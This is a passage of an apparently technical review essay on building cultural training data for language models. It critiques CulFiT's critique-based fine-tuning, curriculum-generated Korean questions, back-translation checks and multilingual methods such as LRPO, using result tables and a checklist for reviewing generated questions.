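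The method can help a model use what it already associates with a country. It can't correct false associations or supply missing knowledge, because no outside information enters after the first 260 survey questions. Using fewer of those questions made almost no difference. The model's average match with survey responses was 67.28 on a 100-point scale with one question per topic, compared with 67.29 with all 260.

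GPT-4o reviewed 260 of the generated questions and rated 88.5 percent of them complete, well formed and on topic. It did not check whether they made sense to a person. For example, one question that passed the researchers' filter is about how important it is to the respondent that new technology at work should increase income inequality.

### Starting from a school curriculum

Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*, wanted open-ended questions on subjects that a society itself considers important, so they took 357 learning goals from South Korea's social studies curriculum. Each goal has an objective, such as understanding recent social changes, and a longer explanation of what pupils should learn.

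1. Solar Pro 2, a model from the Korean company Upstage, writes a question for each goal. GPT-4o scores it from 1 to 5, and the model revises it up to five times until it scores 5.
2. GPT-4o removes questions that have little to do with Korea. For example, it rejected one about the general causes of colonialism but accepted one about how Korean life changed under Japanese colonial rule. Questions for 158 of the 357 goals remained.
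3. The model rephrases each question in two other styles. It then makes three Korean versions of each: one that names no country, one about "our" country and one that names Korea.
4. One of the researchers, who grew up in Korea, checks and edits the questions. The model translates the version that names Korea into English, Chinese and Japanese.
5. Four open models answer every question at three levels of difficulty. Another round of scoring and revision checks the language, the difficulty and the fit with the learning goal.

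This produced 34,128 question-answer pairs. The questions sound more natural than CulFiT's. In one, the user asks how low birth rates, ageing and digitalisation are affecting daily life in South Korea and how to adapt. The version without a country name is also useful, because people writing in Korean often take the Korean setting for granted.

The curriculum determines what the answers should cover but doesn't supply all the facts, so an answer can match the learning goal and still contain a wrong number. For example, the advanced answer to the question about birth rates gives South Korea's fertility rate for 2023 as 0.78 children per woman. That was the official figure for 2022, and the rate for 2023 was 0.72.

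A curriculum can teach a model more about institutions, history and civic norms than about everyday habits that schools don't teach. It also reflects the state's view of the country. Yoo and colleagues accept that their data may inherit this bias, and they deliberately follow the curriculum on disputed topics. They add that the approach suits South Korea, where the state and the culture largely coincide, better than countries with several cultures.

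### Whether the generator passes on its own slant

The main objection to this approach is that a generator model with a Western bias will produce training data with the same bias. Li and colleagues themselves warned in the CultureLLM paper that asking a model directly for cultural data could produce errors because the model is biased. The usual reply is that the answers come from a source text, so the generator model only rephrases what people from the culture have said or written.

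Yoo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on several datasets and tested it on questions about Korea, which gives some idea of how much the source text contributes. Besides BLEnD and CulturalBench, they used CLIcK, another test of cultural knowledge, and KorNAT, which measures agreement with Korean social values and common knowledge. The scores are percentages.

| Training data | CLIcK | BLEnD | CulturalBench | KorNAT |
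|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 84.2 | 58.5 | 67.9 |
| General questions, translated into Korean | 61.5 | 85.3 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| The curriculum text itself | 63.3 | 86.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| Questions generated without the curriculum | 63.6 | 87.0 | 62.4 | 73.6 |
| Questions generated from the curriculum | 66.2 | 89.1 | 63.4 | 74.4 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on the source text. On CLIcK, the full method gained 7.5 points over the untrained model, and the version without the curriculum gained 4.9. On KorNAT, the curriculum accounted for only 0.8 points of the 6.5-point gain, which could be chance. The models evidently knew a lot about Korea already. South Korea is well documented online, so source texts probably matter more for countries the generator model knows less about.

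A source text also does little to control which questions are asked or how they are framed. One writer might use a paragraph on hijab rules to ask about social tensions, while another might use it to ask what the garment means to the women who wear it. Both answers could be faithful to the paragraph, but a model trained on thousands of questions of the first kind would learn to associate the hijab mainly with conflict. The source texts can also be slanted, for instance by inaccurate self-reports in surveys, as Adilazuarda and colleagues point out.

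So the reply only partly succeeds. Tying answers to a source reduces invention and makes mistakes traceable, but the choice of questions still depends on the generator model. Researchers could test this model's influence directly and cheaply by having an American, a Chinese and a Korean model write questions from the same paragraphs, then asking local readers to judge the framing without knowing which model wrote each question.

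### Checking a sample of the questions

The faults in the published examples suggest the following review before training starts.

1. **Sample each country separately.** CulFiT covers more than 100 countries, so a random sample of 500 questions would include about five per country. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 5 percent of a country's questions, reviewers need to read 59 of them.
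2. **Swap the country.** Put another country's name in the question and the reference answer. If the answer is still true, as with kin selection in France, drop the question.
3. **Look for loaded questions.** Ask whether an honest answer could reject the premise. Rewrite questions like the one about the rug, or drop them if the source is an advertisement.
4. **Ask whether anyone would type it.** Give local readers the question without the paragraph. Shorten it if it contains most of the answer.
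5. **Trace the answer.** Find each claim in the source text and mark those that the generator model added. Then check names, dates and numbers elsewhere, since the source may be wrong or out of date.
6. **Separate facts from explanations.** If the source is a survey, it supports the opinion but not the reason that a model gives for it. Have people from the culture judge the reasons.
7. **Compare reworded questions with the originals.** Read the changed words side by side. A similarity score can miss a change as serious as "pride" to "vanity".
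8. **Check the labels.** Flag questions that cover several countries, because a single cultural group or language won't fit them.
9. **Compare the framing across countries.** List the themes of the questions for each country. If those about one country are mostly about conflict and those about another mostly about food, go back to the source texts and write more varied questions.

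## Writing critiques of the model's own answers

A question and a reference answer are enough for supervised fine-tuning, but they don't reflect what a particular model already knows, which varies a lot between models. On BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge, Feng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 did better than Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, on China (60 percent against 54), while Aya did better on Indonesia (67 percent against 50). If models were trained on mistakes that models make in general, much of the training would cover things that one model or the other already gets right. So in CulFiT the target model answers every question first, and the generator model then writes a critique of that answer.

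In their second round of training, Shi and colleagues selected the items on which their model did poorly, but they didn't tell the model what was wrong with its answers. Feng and colleagues wanted to add this information. They cite a 1982 psychological theory that people regulate their behaviour by comparing it with a standard and reducing the difference.

### From two answers to one critique

The procedure needs a reference answer $A_g$ (the g stands for "golden") and the target model's answer $A_t$ to the same question. The target model is first given a few sample answers so that it follows the instructions and its answer is reasonably good.

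1. The generator model $\mathcal{G}$ splits both answers into knowledge units. The reference answer gives $n$ units and the target model's answer gives $m$:

$$A_g^u = \mathcal{G}(A_g) = [A_g^1, \dots, A_g^n], \qquad A_t^u = \mathcal{G}(A_t) = [A_t^1, \dots, A_t^m].$$

2. For each reference unit $A_g^i$, it looks for the most relevant unit $A_t^j$ in the target model's answer.
3. It labels the reference unit as equivalent if the two units mean the same, unaddressed if the target model's answer has no such unit, and contradictory if the two conflict.
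4. It writes a short critique $C_r$ of the unit. For an equivalent unit this is just "Roughly the same". Otherwise it names what is missing or corrects the mistake. The result is a triple, $T_i = \{A_g^i, A_t^j, C_r\}$.
5. A model summarises all the triples in a single critique, $C = \text{LLM}(P, (T_1, \dots, T_k))$, where $P$ is the prompt for the summary.

Splitting an answer into units is hard. An answer about the "Whisper" rug, for example, yields seven units. One of them, "This integration reflects the rich textile heritage of China", repeats the question and makes no sense without the unit before it. Another attributes three properties to rugs made with English wool, saying it makes them soft, durable and stain-resistant. If the target model mentions only durability, none of the three labels fits, because none covers a partial match.

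The critique also doesn't comment on false statements by the target model unless they conflict with a reference unit, because each entry in the critique starts from one. For example, if the reference answer didn't cover weddings, the critique wouldn't mention a wedding custom that the model had invented.

The labels change only the wording of the critique. The model still learns to reproduce the whole reference answer, including the units it already had right. Feng and colleagues call these units equivalent and describe them as needing no further training.

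### Eggs in Chinese culture

The worked example in the CulFiT paper is about what eggs mean in Chinese culture. It shows the comparison for three reference units.

| Reference unit | Target model's unit | Label | Short critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs symbolize fertility and new life | Eggs symbolize fertility and new life because they can hatch | Equivalent | Roughly the same |
| Eggs represent blessings and auspiciousness | "Not addressed clearly" | Unaddressed | The answer leaves out blessings and auspiciousness, and adding them would make it more complete |
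| Eggs play an integral role in many aspects of Chinese life | "Contradictory" | Contradictory | The answer does not convey this integral role, and acknowledging it would give a fuller picture |

The first two labels are right, but the third is wrong because the critique beside it describes an omission. To contradict the reference unit, the target model would have had to write something like "eggs have little importance in China outside the kitchen". The entry quotes no such statement and has the word "Contradictory" where the target model's words should be, so a reader can't check the label.

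The prompt probably caused this. It gives the generator model fixed wording for a match and for an omission but none for a contradiction, and the output format has no separate field for the label. A better format would add that field and require an exact quotation of the conflicting sentence. A simple program could then reject any "contradictory" label whose quotation doesn't occur in the target model's answer.

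The generator model then writes a summary, which includes the points that align closely and lists what the answer overlooks: blessings and auspiciousness, eggs as New Year gifts, their place in rituals and cooking, fortune-telling, mooncakes, the symbolism of the yolk, eggshell folk art, eggs boiled in urine, and the broader role of eggs in Chinese life. The last item is the mislabelled unit. The summary lists it as needing more discussion, so the false label disappears by chance.

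If the summary had kept the mislabelled contradiction, the target model's training input would contain an answer with no false claims and a critique reporting a contradiction. The reference answer, which the model has to reproduce, would keep the old point and add a new one. After many such examples, the model would learn to respond to "contradictory" by adding a sentence. When a critique correctly reported a contradiction, the model might then add the correct claim without removing the wrong one. The harm is limited in CulFiT because the model is only given critiques as input and never learns to write them. If it did, it would copy the mislabelling directly.

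The example is also weak because its critique treats everything in the reference answer as required, and so faults the model's answer for omitting eggs boiled in boys' urine. These eggs are a speciality of Dongyang, a city in Zhejiang province, and most Chinese people would hardly think of them when asked what eggs mean in their culture.

CulFiT also treats a fact missing from an answer as a gap in the model's knowledge. The target model may have learned that many mooncakes contain a salted egg yolk but left it out of its answer. Asking it directly what is inside a mooncake would be an easy way to check. Without such follow-up questions, some of the "knowledge gaps" CulFiT finds are only differences in length or in the choice of details.

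A false reference answer does more damage, because the critique then "corrects" a model that was right. To illustrate their scoring, Feng and colleagues print a list of reference units about sport in Afghanistan, which includes the false claim that the national football team qualified for the 2014 World Cup. If the same unit appeared in the training data, a target model that answered correctly would get the label "contradictory" and then learn the false claim.

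### Why the critic needs a reference answer

Having the target model find its own mistakes without a reference answer would be simpler, but it is a bad idea because a model's review can make its answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 percent after one review, and GPT-4's fell from 82.0 percent to 79.5 percent.

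When the researchers used the correct answers to decide which responses to leave alone, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7 percent. Reaching that score takes little skill at revising, because the test has five options per question and the model got up to two more tries. Guessing among the remaining options would have fixed half of its mistakes and given a score of about 88 percent. The model lacked a way to identify its wrong answers.

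Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and came to a similar conclusion. Models can usually improve an answer if they get reliable feedback, but they have trouble producing that feedback themselves. The survey found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks with only its own prompted feedback. Exceptions included tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check separately, such as naming politicians born in New York. Such tasks are the best support in the earlier literature for CulFiT's knowledge units, because a single claim like "people give eggs at New Year" is easier to check than a whole paragraph.

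Feng and colleagues also cite *CRITIC*, by Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), for the finding that free-form critiques can spoil correct answers. In that study, two OpenAI models criticised and revised their answers to factual questions, with or without Google. With Google, their average F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the accepted answers, rose by 5.6 and 7.7 points. Without it, one score fell by 0.03 and the other rose by 2.33. One model's score on school mathematics also fell, from 70.1 to 68.3 percent, when it had to correct its programs without running them. Unaided critiques therefore did little good and occasionally some harm. Huang and colleagues have more direct evidence of spoiled answers, because they found that when GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a mathematics problem, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

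All these results come from models that are now old. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) note in *Critique Fine-Tuning* that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, revived interest in self-correction. Such reasoning probably matters less for cultural facts, because it can't supply facts about a custom that was missing from the model's training data. The critic still needs outside information, which CulFiT provides through the reference answer.

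Using the reference answer is legitimate in training, where the correct answer is supposed to be known. But it means CulFiT avoids the main cause of the earlier failures whether or not it splits the answers into units. Feng and colleagues don't compare their critiques with free-form ones based on the same reference answers, so they can't show that the splitting helps. They also don't report how often the labels are right, although Kamoi and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of feedback directly. Wang and colleagues read 50 of the mathematics critiques that GPT-4o had written for them and found inaccuracies in about 20 percent. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere between 11 and 33 percent.

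### The effect of removing the critiques

Feng and colleagues trained a second version of their Llama 3.1 model on the reference answers alone, without the critiques or the target model's own answers. On GlobalCultureQA, their 1,104-question test set, this version had a cultural F1 of 68.57, compared with 72.94 for the full version and 64.53 for the untrained model. By this measure, the critiques account for about half of CulFiT's total gain of 8.4 points.

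A second comparison in the same paper shows a smaller effect. It removes "target-aware data", which sounds like nearly the same thing the first comparison removed, and gives a score of 70.94. The paper doesn't explain why the two versions' scores differ by more than 2 points. Perhaps the second version skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether. If so, training on bare reference answers was worse than no supervised fine-tuning, and the critiques partly made up for the loss from that training. With Qwen2.5 as the target model, the same removal lowered the score by only 0.55 points, from 68.81 to 68.26.

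It is also unclear what produced the gain. Removing the critique took the model's own answer out of the input as well, so any of three things could have helped:

- the content of the critique;
- the contrast between the model's own answer and a better one;
- the different format of the training examples.

Recall, the share of the reference units that an answer covers, rose by 3.6 points, and precision, the share of the answer's own units that match the reference, rose by 5.2. The larger gain in precision is unexpected because the critique in the eggs example is almost entirely about omissions, and fixing omissions should mainly improve recall. The model may have learned what kind of detail the reference answers contain, as well as how to fill its gaps, though this is only slight evidence.

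In supervised fine-tuning, the model practises revising a faulty answer with the help of a critique. Oddly, the finished model gets no critique when it is used, because users just ask it a question.

Critiques may even hinder the learning of facts. Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the model's internal score for the correct next token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. If a model that sees only the question gives "New Year" a probability of 0.2, the increase is proportional to 0.8. If the critique has just mentioned New Year gifts, the probability might be 0.9, and the increase would be proportional to only 0.1. Because the model can copy the fact from its input, training may do less to store that fact in its weights.

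The critiques still improved the score, so they must have some benefit that outweighs this, at least on GlobalCultureQA. But Feng and colleagues built that test with the same procedure as the training data, so a model that has learned the style and scope of the reference answers has an advantage on it.

### Training on critiques in other fields

Research on critiques as training data has grown quickly since 2025, mostly in mathematics and logic puzzles. A central question in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, is whether the critique should stay in the model's input during training. Early studies left it out and trained only on the improved answer, while later ones kept it so that the model could learn how a critique leads to a correction. CulFiT also keeps the critique in the input. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) does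 the same with its feedback, but that feedback describes the answer the model is about to learn.

The most relevant experiment is by Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They studied exactly the situation in which critiques are available in training but not afterwards, and they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model as Feng and colleagues. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

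- **Reward only.** The model gets a reward according to how good its answer is.
- **Critique in the input.** The model answers, reads a critique and answers again, with rewards for both answers.
- **Distillation.** The model also learns to give its improved second answer in response to the question alone.
- **Prediction.** The model also learns to write the critique.

The table shows how well the trained models did on their first try, without any critique. The puzzle is Knights and Knaves, in which the solver works out who is lying. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and the models tested on it here were trained on a dataset named DAPO. The story scores range from 1 to 10.

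| Training | Knights and Knaves | MATH500 | Story writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.20 |
| Reward only | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.83 |
| Critique in the input | 35.2% | 52.3% | 6.41 |
| Distillation | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.80 |
| Prediction | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.40 |

Training with critiques in the input gave no benefit on these tasks once the critiques were removed, except on a puzzle about grids of zeros and ones, where it scored 95.0 percent and reward-only training scored 12.5 percent. The other two methods did well on all the tasks. Distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with only a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", so the content of the critiques mattered.

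This counts against CulFiT's layout, which resembles the weakest way of using critiques here. The resemblance isn't exact, because CulFiT trains its model to copy reference answers, while Song's models learn from rewards. Mixing in examples that have only the question as input would be easy to try, and would let the model also practise the task users will give it.

*Double-Checker* (2025) trains a model to critique its own answer at inference time and revise it until the model judges it correct. On cultural questions, the model would still miss errors that it lacks the knowledge to recognise.

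Wang and colleagues trained a model to write critiques instead of giving it critiques as input. The model reads a question and a possibly wrong answer, and learns to write GPT-4o's critique of that answer. After training on 50,000 such examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers. With shorter critiques, about as long as the ordinary training answers, it still averaged 55.2 percent. The trained model answers new questions directly, without a critique. These results are good evidence that a model can learn more from critiques than from correct answers, at least when it has to write the critiques itself.

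In the same study, the model averaged 55.1 percent across the six tests when the critiques were about its own solutions, 2 points lower than when they were about solutions from the original dataset. Most of the difference comes from one test, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that a model learns more from its own mistakes than from mistakes in other solutions.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found some evidence in favour of targeting. Their critic, like CulFiT's, is given both the reference solution and the model's attempt. It copies the correct steps, fixes the first wrong one and continues from there. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, is then trained to answer as it would with this text in its prompt. It solved 35.8 percent of the test problems on average, compared with 30.6 percent when the text was the reference solution alone. The test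 had only 30 problems, so the difference is fewer than two problems, and the researchers chose the best stage of training by its score on those same problems.

Their explanation is more useful than the scores. A reference solution differs in wording and approach from the model's attempt even where the attempt is right, so training on it pushes the model away from correct steps as well as wrong ones. Cultural answers should have this problem too, since two good answers about eggs can share few words or details. A critique that marks some points as "Roughly the same" could in principle protect those points, but in CulFiT it can't do much because the model still has to reproduce the reference answer.

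Kara and Ersoy also noticed that when the critic quoted a wrong step in full before correcting it, the model tended to repeat that step. CulFiT could encourage the same copying because it puts the whole faulty answer into the input. Training towards the reference answer should counteract this, but the risk is another reason to test the effect of the model's own answer separately.

Other studies add smaller points:

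- In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), adding written feedback raised the average score on reasoning tests by only 0.6 points, out of a total gain of 5.9 from four changes to the training.
- *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) got the best results with two critiques of wrong answers for every one that confirmed a right answer. CulFiT has no such balance, and a reference answer with ten or more units will nearly always turn up something to criticise.
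- In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), a model that learned from its own short critiques gained as much on the new task as with the best supervised fine-tuning, and lost none of its earlier abilities. The researchers also tried GPT-5 mini as a critic on arithmetic problems whose reference answers used base 9, but it had trouble accepting that convention. A generator model with firm Western assumptions might likewise resist a reference answer that conflicts with them.

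These studies support learning from critiques in general much better than they support CulFiT's version. The large gains came from models that had to write the critique, or to give the improved answer without seeing the critique. In several of these studies, the critic also wrote new critiques as training went on. CulFiT's critiques describe the model as it was before training, so they become less accurate as the model improves.

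### Experiments that would settle the question

A few more training runs would show where CulFiT's gain comes from. In each, the model would learn to produce the same reference answers, and only the input would change.

| Input | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Question | Existing result without critiques (68.57) |
| Question and own answer | Shows whether the contrast with its own answer is enough |
| Question, own answer and critique | Existing result for CulFiT (72.94) |
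| Question, own answer and a critique from a different question | Shows whether the content of the critique matters or only the format |
| Question, another model's answer and a critique of it | Shows whether the mistakes have to be the model's own |
| Question alone in half of the examples, the full input in the rest | Shows whether practice without a critique helps |

Only the fifth run would need new critiques. Each version should be trained for the same number of steps and repeated with several random seeds, because the differences could be as small as the half point seen with Qwen2.5. Ideally, the test questions would be written by people, so that imitating the generator model's style brings no advantage.

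## Putting the data into several languages

Feng and colleagues translate CulFiT's training data because people often ask about a culture in its own language, and a model may produce a fact in one language but not in another. Their example, the question about the Yin-Yang school, is an odd argument for translation, and newer studies provide a better one. The model gave the expected answer in Chinese but failed in English, so it needed practice in English.

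### Knowledge that depends on the language of the question

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams, and had GPT-5.5 translate them into English. Some questions, such as those on mathematics, have the same answer everywhere, but others need local knowledge that English sources seldom cover, such as folk practices or traditional instruments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Guessing would score 25.

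| Model | Same answer everywhere: original language | English | Local knowledge: original language | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 60.1 | 69.7 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

The large commercial models did better in the original language, and the small open ones did better in English. Translation faults explain some of the commercial models' losses in English, since even the questions with universal answers became harder for them. But for all five models, the original-language score minus the English score was 5 to 10 points higher on questions that need local knowledge than on questions with universal answers. Llama's figure is the least reliable because its scores are close to chance.

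Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these two effects in about 80 models and 13 languages. They assume that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta - b)$, and they estimate a separate ability for each language and type of question. The advantage of the local language is then

$$\text{KnowledgeGap} = (\theta_{\text{local}} - \theta_{\text{English}})_{\text{cultural}} - (\theta_{\text{local}} - \theta_{\text{English}})_{\text{general}}.$$

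On general questions the difference averaged −0.79, so a model that would answer a question correctly 50 percent of the time in English would do so only 31 percent of the time in the local language. After correcting for this difference, models accessed cultural knowledge better in the local language in 98 percent of the model-language combinations.

That figure is probably too high. The general questions were written in English and translated into the local languages, while the cultural ones were written in the local languages and translated into English. Translation errors therefore lower the local-language scores on general questions and the English scores on cultural ones, and both effects increase the gap. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which reduces the problem. The INCLUDE-2.0 comparison avoids most of it because all of its translations were into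 English.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tests whether 18 open models still answer mythology questions correctly when the wording or the language changes. The correlation in correctness was 0.57 between different wordings in one language and 0.29 between English and the language of the culture. Neither language was better for every culture, so each seems to bring out some knowledge that the other misses.

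### How CulFiT translates its data

For each English training example $U$, the generator model $\mathcal{G}$ translates the question $Q$, both answers ($A_g$ and $A_t$) and the critique $C$ into a language $L$ of the culture and back:

$$U_{\text{target}} = \mathcal{G}(U, L), \qquad U_{\text{back}} = \mathcal{G}(U_{\text{target}} \to U), \qquad U = (Q, A_g, A_t, C).$$

Finally, the procedure compares the meaning of $U_{\text{back}}$ with that of the English original. Feng and colleagues don't report how close the two must be or how many translations failed.

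The resulting dataset has 25,344 examples in English and 20,140 in other languages. It covers 24 languages, so if that count includes English, the others average about 880 examples each.

The target model is meant to train on its own mistakes, but translated critiques may not describe the mistakes it makes in other languages. It answered only in English, so an Indonesian critique describes a mistake it made in English, and the studies above suggest that its mistakes in Indonesian would be partly different. Asking the target model the questions again in each language would fix this, but every new answer would need its own critique.

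### What back-translation catches and misses

Back-translation is good at finding changes of meaning. If "people do not open gifts immediately" loses its "not" in the Indonesian translation, the back-translated English will contradict the original. The check can also expose missing sentences and wrong numbers.

Translating the text back into English can't detect errors in distinctions that English doesn't make. For example, Chinese has different words for a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother. A translation about wedding duties could use the wrong one, and it would still be translated back as "uncle".

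Translating the text back into English can also miss stilted language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a reviewer found English words left in Hindi training data. The researchers then told the translating model to use everyday Hindi, giving three versions of "horizontal" as an example: a common word, a formal one and the English word in Hindi script. All three would translate back to "horizontal". A word left in English comes back unchanged, so the check may even favour overly literal translations.

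Translation also preserves an English framing. The question about the "Whisper" rug would still sound like an advertisement in Chinese, and a false reference answer would still be false. Worse, if a translator improved a question by replacing a foreign example with a local one, the meaning would change, and the check might reject the better version.

A separate polishing step might help with style. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) fine-tuned models to translate and found that their output became more natural when they were trained on existing translations polished by GPT-4, but not when they were trained on GPT-4's own translations. CulFiT could have a model rewrite each translation for fluency, then use back-translation to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

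### CulFiT's evidence for the translations

When Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on only the English critiques, its cultural F1 on GlobalCultureQA was 70.79, compared with 72.94 for the full version. The translations account for about a quarter of CulFiT's total gain of 8.4 points. Without them, precision fell by 3.8 points but recall fell by only 0.6, meaning the model covered about as much of the reference answers but added more statements that didn't match them. This makes sense, because the translations add no new facts to the English data.

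The test covers 23 languages, but the paper gives only the overall score, so the gain could come from better answers in the local languages, in English or in both. It is also unclear how much a second training run would change either score.

The other test uses MMLU, the set of exam questions, and MMMLU, its translation into 14 languages. Feng and colleagues chose 150 questions at random from subjects related to culture, such as world religions and sociology, and compared the models' scores in English and in translation.

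| Model | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 with CulFiT | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5 with CulFiT | 66.4 | 67.9 |

A score near 50 percent on 150 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 150} = 0.041$, or 4.1 points, so the 95 percent margin is about 8 points either way. The English gains of 0.5 and 0.2 points are smaller than the 0.67 points a single question is worth, so they show no change.

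The margin of error for the translated scores depends on how much a model's answers to the same question vary between languages. If every translation counted as a new question, the difference between two models on the resulting 2,100 questions would have a margin of about 3 points. If the translations added no information, the margin would be about 11 points, or somewhat less because both models answer the same questions. Llama's gain of 10.5 points is therefore probably real, but Qwen's gain of 4 points could be chance.

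Strangely, Llama also scored 12.4 points higher in translation than in English on the same questions after training. Llama 3.1-8B normally does worse outside English, by about 7 points on the general-knowledge questions in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) and by 12 on INCLUDE-2.0 as a whole. None of the four English scores corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 150. For example, 49.6 percent would be 74.4 questions. The researchers may have averaged several runs or used a different number of questions, but the jump to 62.5 is weak evidence until someone repeats the test.

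Feng and colleagues also report that training made the answers more consistent across all 14 languages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) points out that consistency is different from accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in every language is perfectly consistent. Consistency is also not always desirable. The answer to "When do people in Indonesia open gifts?" should be the same in any language, but the answer to "When should I open this gift?" may reasonably depend on where the user seems to be.

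### Translated data compared with data that speakers corrected

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MIDB*, asked professional linguists to correct machine-translated training data in 16 languages. The source was Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions and answers that a language model had written in English. In 485 working days, the linguists revised about 36,800 examples. The corrections were of three kinds:

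- **Localisation, 52.7 percent.** A request for a poem starting with the letter A makes no sense in Thai, which has no such letter. An answer in Japanese listed English punctuation marks.
- **Translation, 24.4 percent.** In one example, the translator had turned the programming keyword "if" into an ordinary word of the target language, which would break the code.
- **Content, 22.9 percent.** These faults were already in the English text, such as an answer that skipped the steps leading to its result.

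Back-translation could have caught at most about a quarter of these faults, since localisation and content problems would remain after the text was translated back. CulFiT should need less localisation than Alpaca because each of its questions is already in the language of the culture it is about. Judging by the published examples, content faults are probably at least as common in CulFiT as in Alpaca.

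The linguists couldn't correct everything, so Liu and colleagues trained a model on their most heavily revised examples and had it correct all the translated Alpaca data. They then fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the original translations and another on the corrected ones. The copy trained on corrected data scored higher on BLEnD in all five languages they tested. The smallest gain was in Arabic, from 15.0 to 16.9, and the largest was in Korean, from 18.5 to 24.2. The average gain was 3.8 points, which the researchers report as a 19.5 percent improvement.

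This is decent evidence that correction helps, but it doesn't show which kind of correction matters. The correcting model also made answers longer and more detailed, which could raise the scores even if localisation didn't improve. Liu and colleagues mention CulFiT as a method that relies on machine translation, but they did not compare their method with it.

A cheaper option is to adapt the questions and have a model answer them in the target language. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) argue that translated prompts keep an English framing and style. When they had a model adapt the prompts to the local culture before generating answers, scores rose by 7 percent on the culture-related part of a translated MMLU and by 2 percent on the rest. For CulFiT, this would mean writing the Indonesian question from the source text instead of translating the English one.

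In *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025), writing directly in the language also worked better than translating. A small Hindi model trained on translated stories scored 6.39 overall, compared with 8.16 for one trained on stories a model generated in Hindi. The small models had to learn the whole language from their training stories, so the effect on a model that already knows Hindi is probably smaller.

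### Letting the model try several languages

CulFiT sets its languages before training. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) introduces LRPO, a method that chooses them during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and receives rewards for good ones. LRPO builds on GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. These answers are normally all in the language of the question, but LRPO includes some in other languages.

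One of the paper's examples is a Japanese question about which city has Ferragamo's flagship store. The model answered "Rome" in Japanese and in English, but "Florence", the right answer, in French. Ordinary GRPO would have compared only Japanese answers, which might never have included the right one.

A component called the router picks the languages:

1. The router looks up a score for each language $\ell$, based on the question's topic $t$ and, if it concerns a particular region, that region $g$. It picks languages at random with probability
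$$p(\ell) \propto \exp\left(\frac{A_{t,\ell} + B_{g,\ell}}{\tau}\right),$$
where $A$ and $B$ are tables of scores and $\tau$ controls how strongly the best languages dominate. A fixed share of the answers stays in the question's own language.
2. The model writes an answer in each chosen language.
3. Each answer earns a reward for its similarity in meaning to a reference answer, with a correction for language pairs that tend to get low similarity scores. An answer in the wrong language earns nothing.
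4. GRPO updates the model. From time to time, the router's scores move towards the average reward that each language has earned.

Guo and colleagues trained three small models on 4,885 examples in 14 languages. Averaged over five tests, LRPO beat GRPO by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by only 0.1 on Llama 3.2-1B and 0.2 on Gemma 3-4B. The table shows Qwen's results with different ways of choosing the languages. CARE tests regional knowledge and conversation, and CARE-pro contains harder questions about local details and foreign cultures.

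| Language of the answers in training | CARE | CARE-pro | Mathematics | Global-MMLU-Lite | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.20 | 5.99 | 24.87 | 49.07 | 28.64 |
| Question's language only (GRPO) | 33.66 | 5.78 | 32.33 | 48.97 | 30.42 |
| 75% question's language, 25% English | 35.40 | 7.65 | 36.25 | 48.00 | 31.78 |
| 25% question's language, 75% English | 33.85 | 7.83 | 37.89 | 48.15 | 31.89 |
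| 25% question's language, the rest at random | 33.95 | 7.23 | 36.62 | 47.55 | 31.36 |
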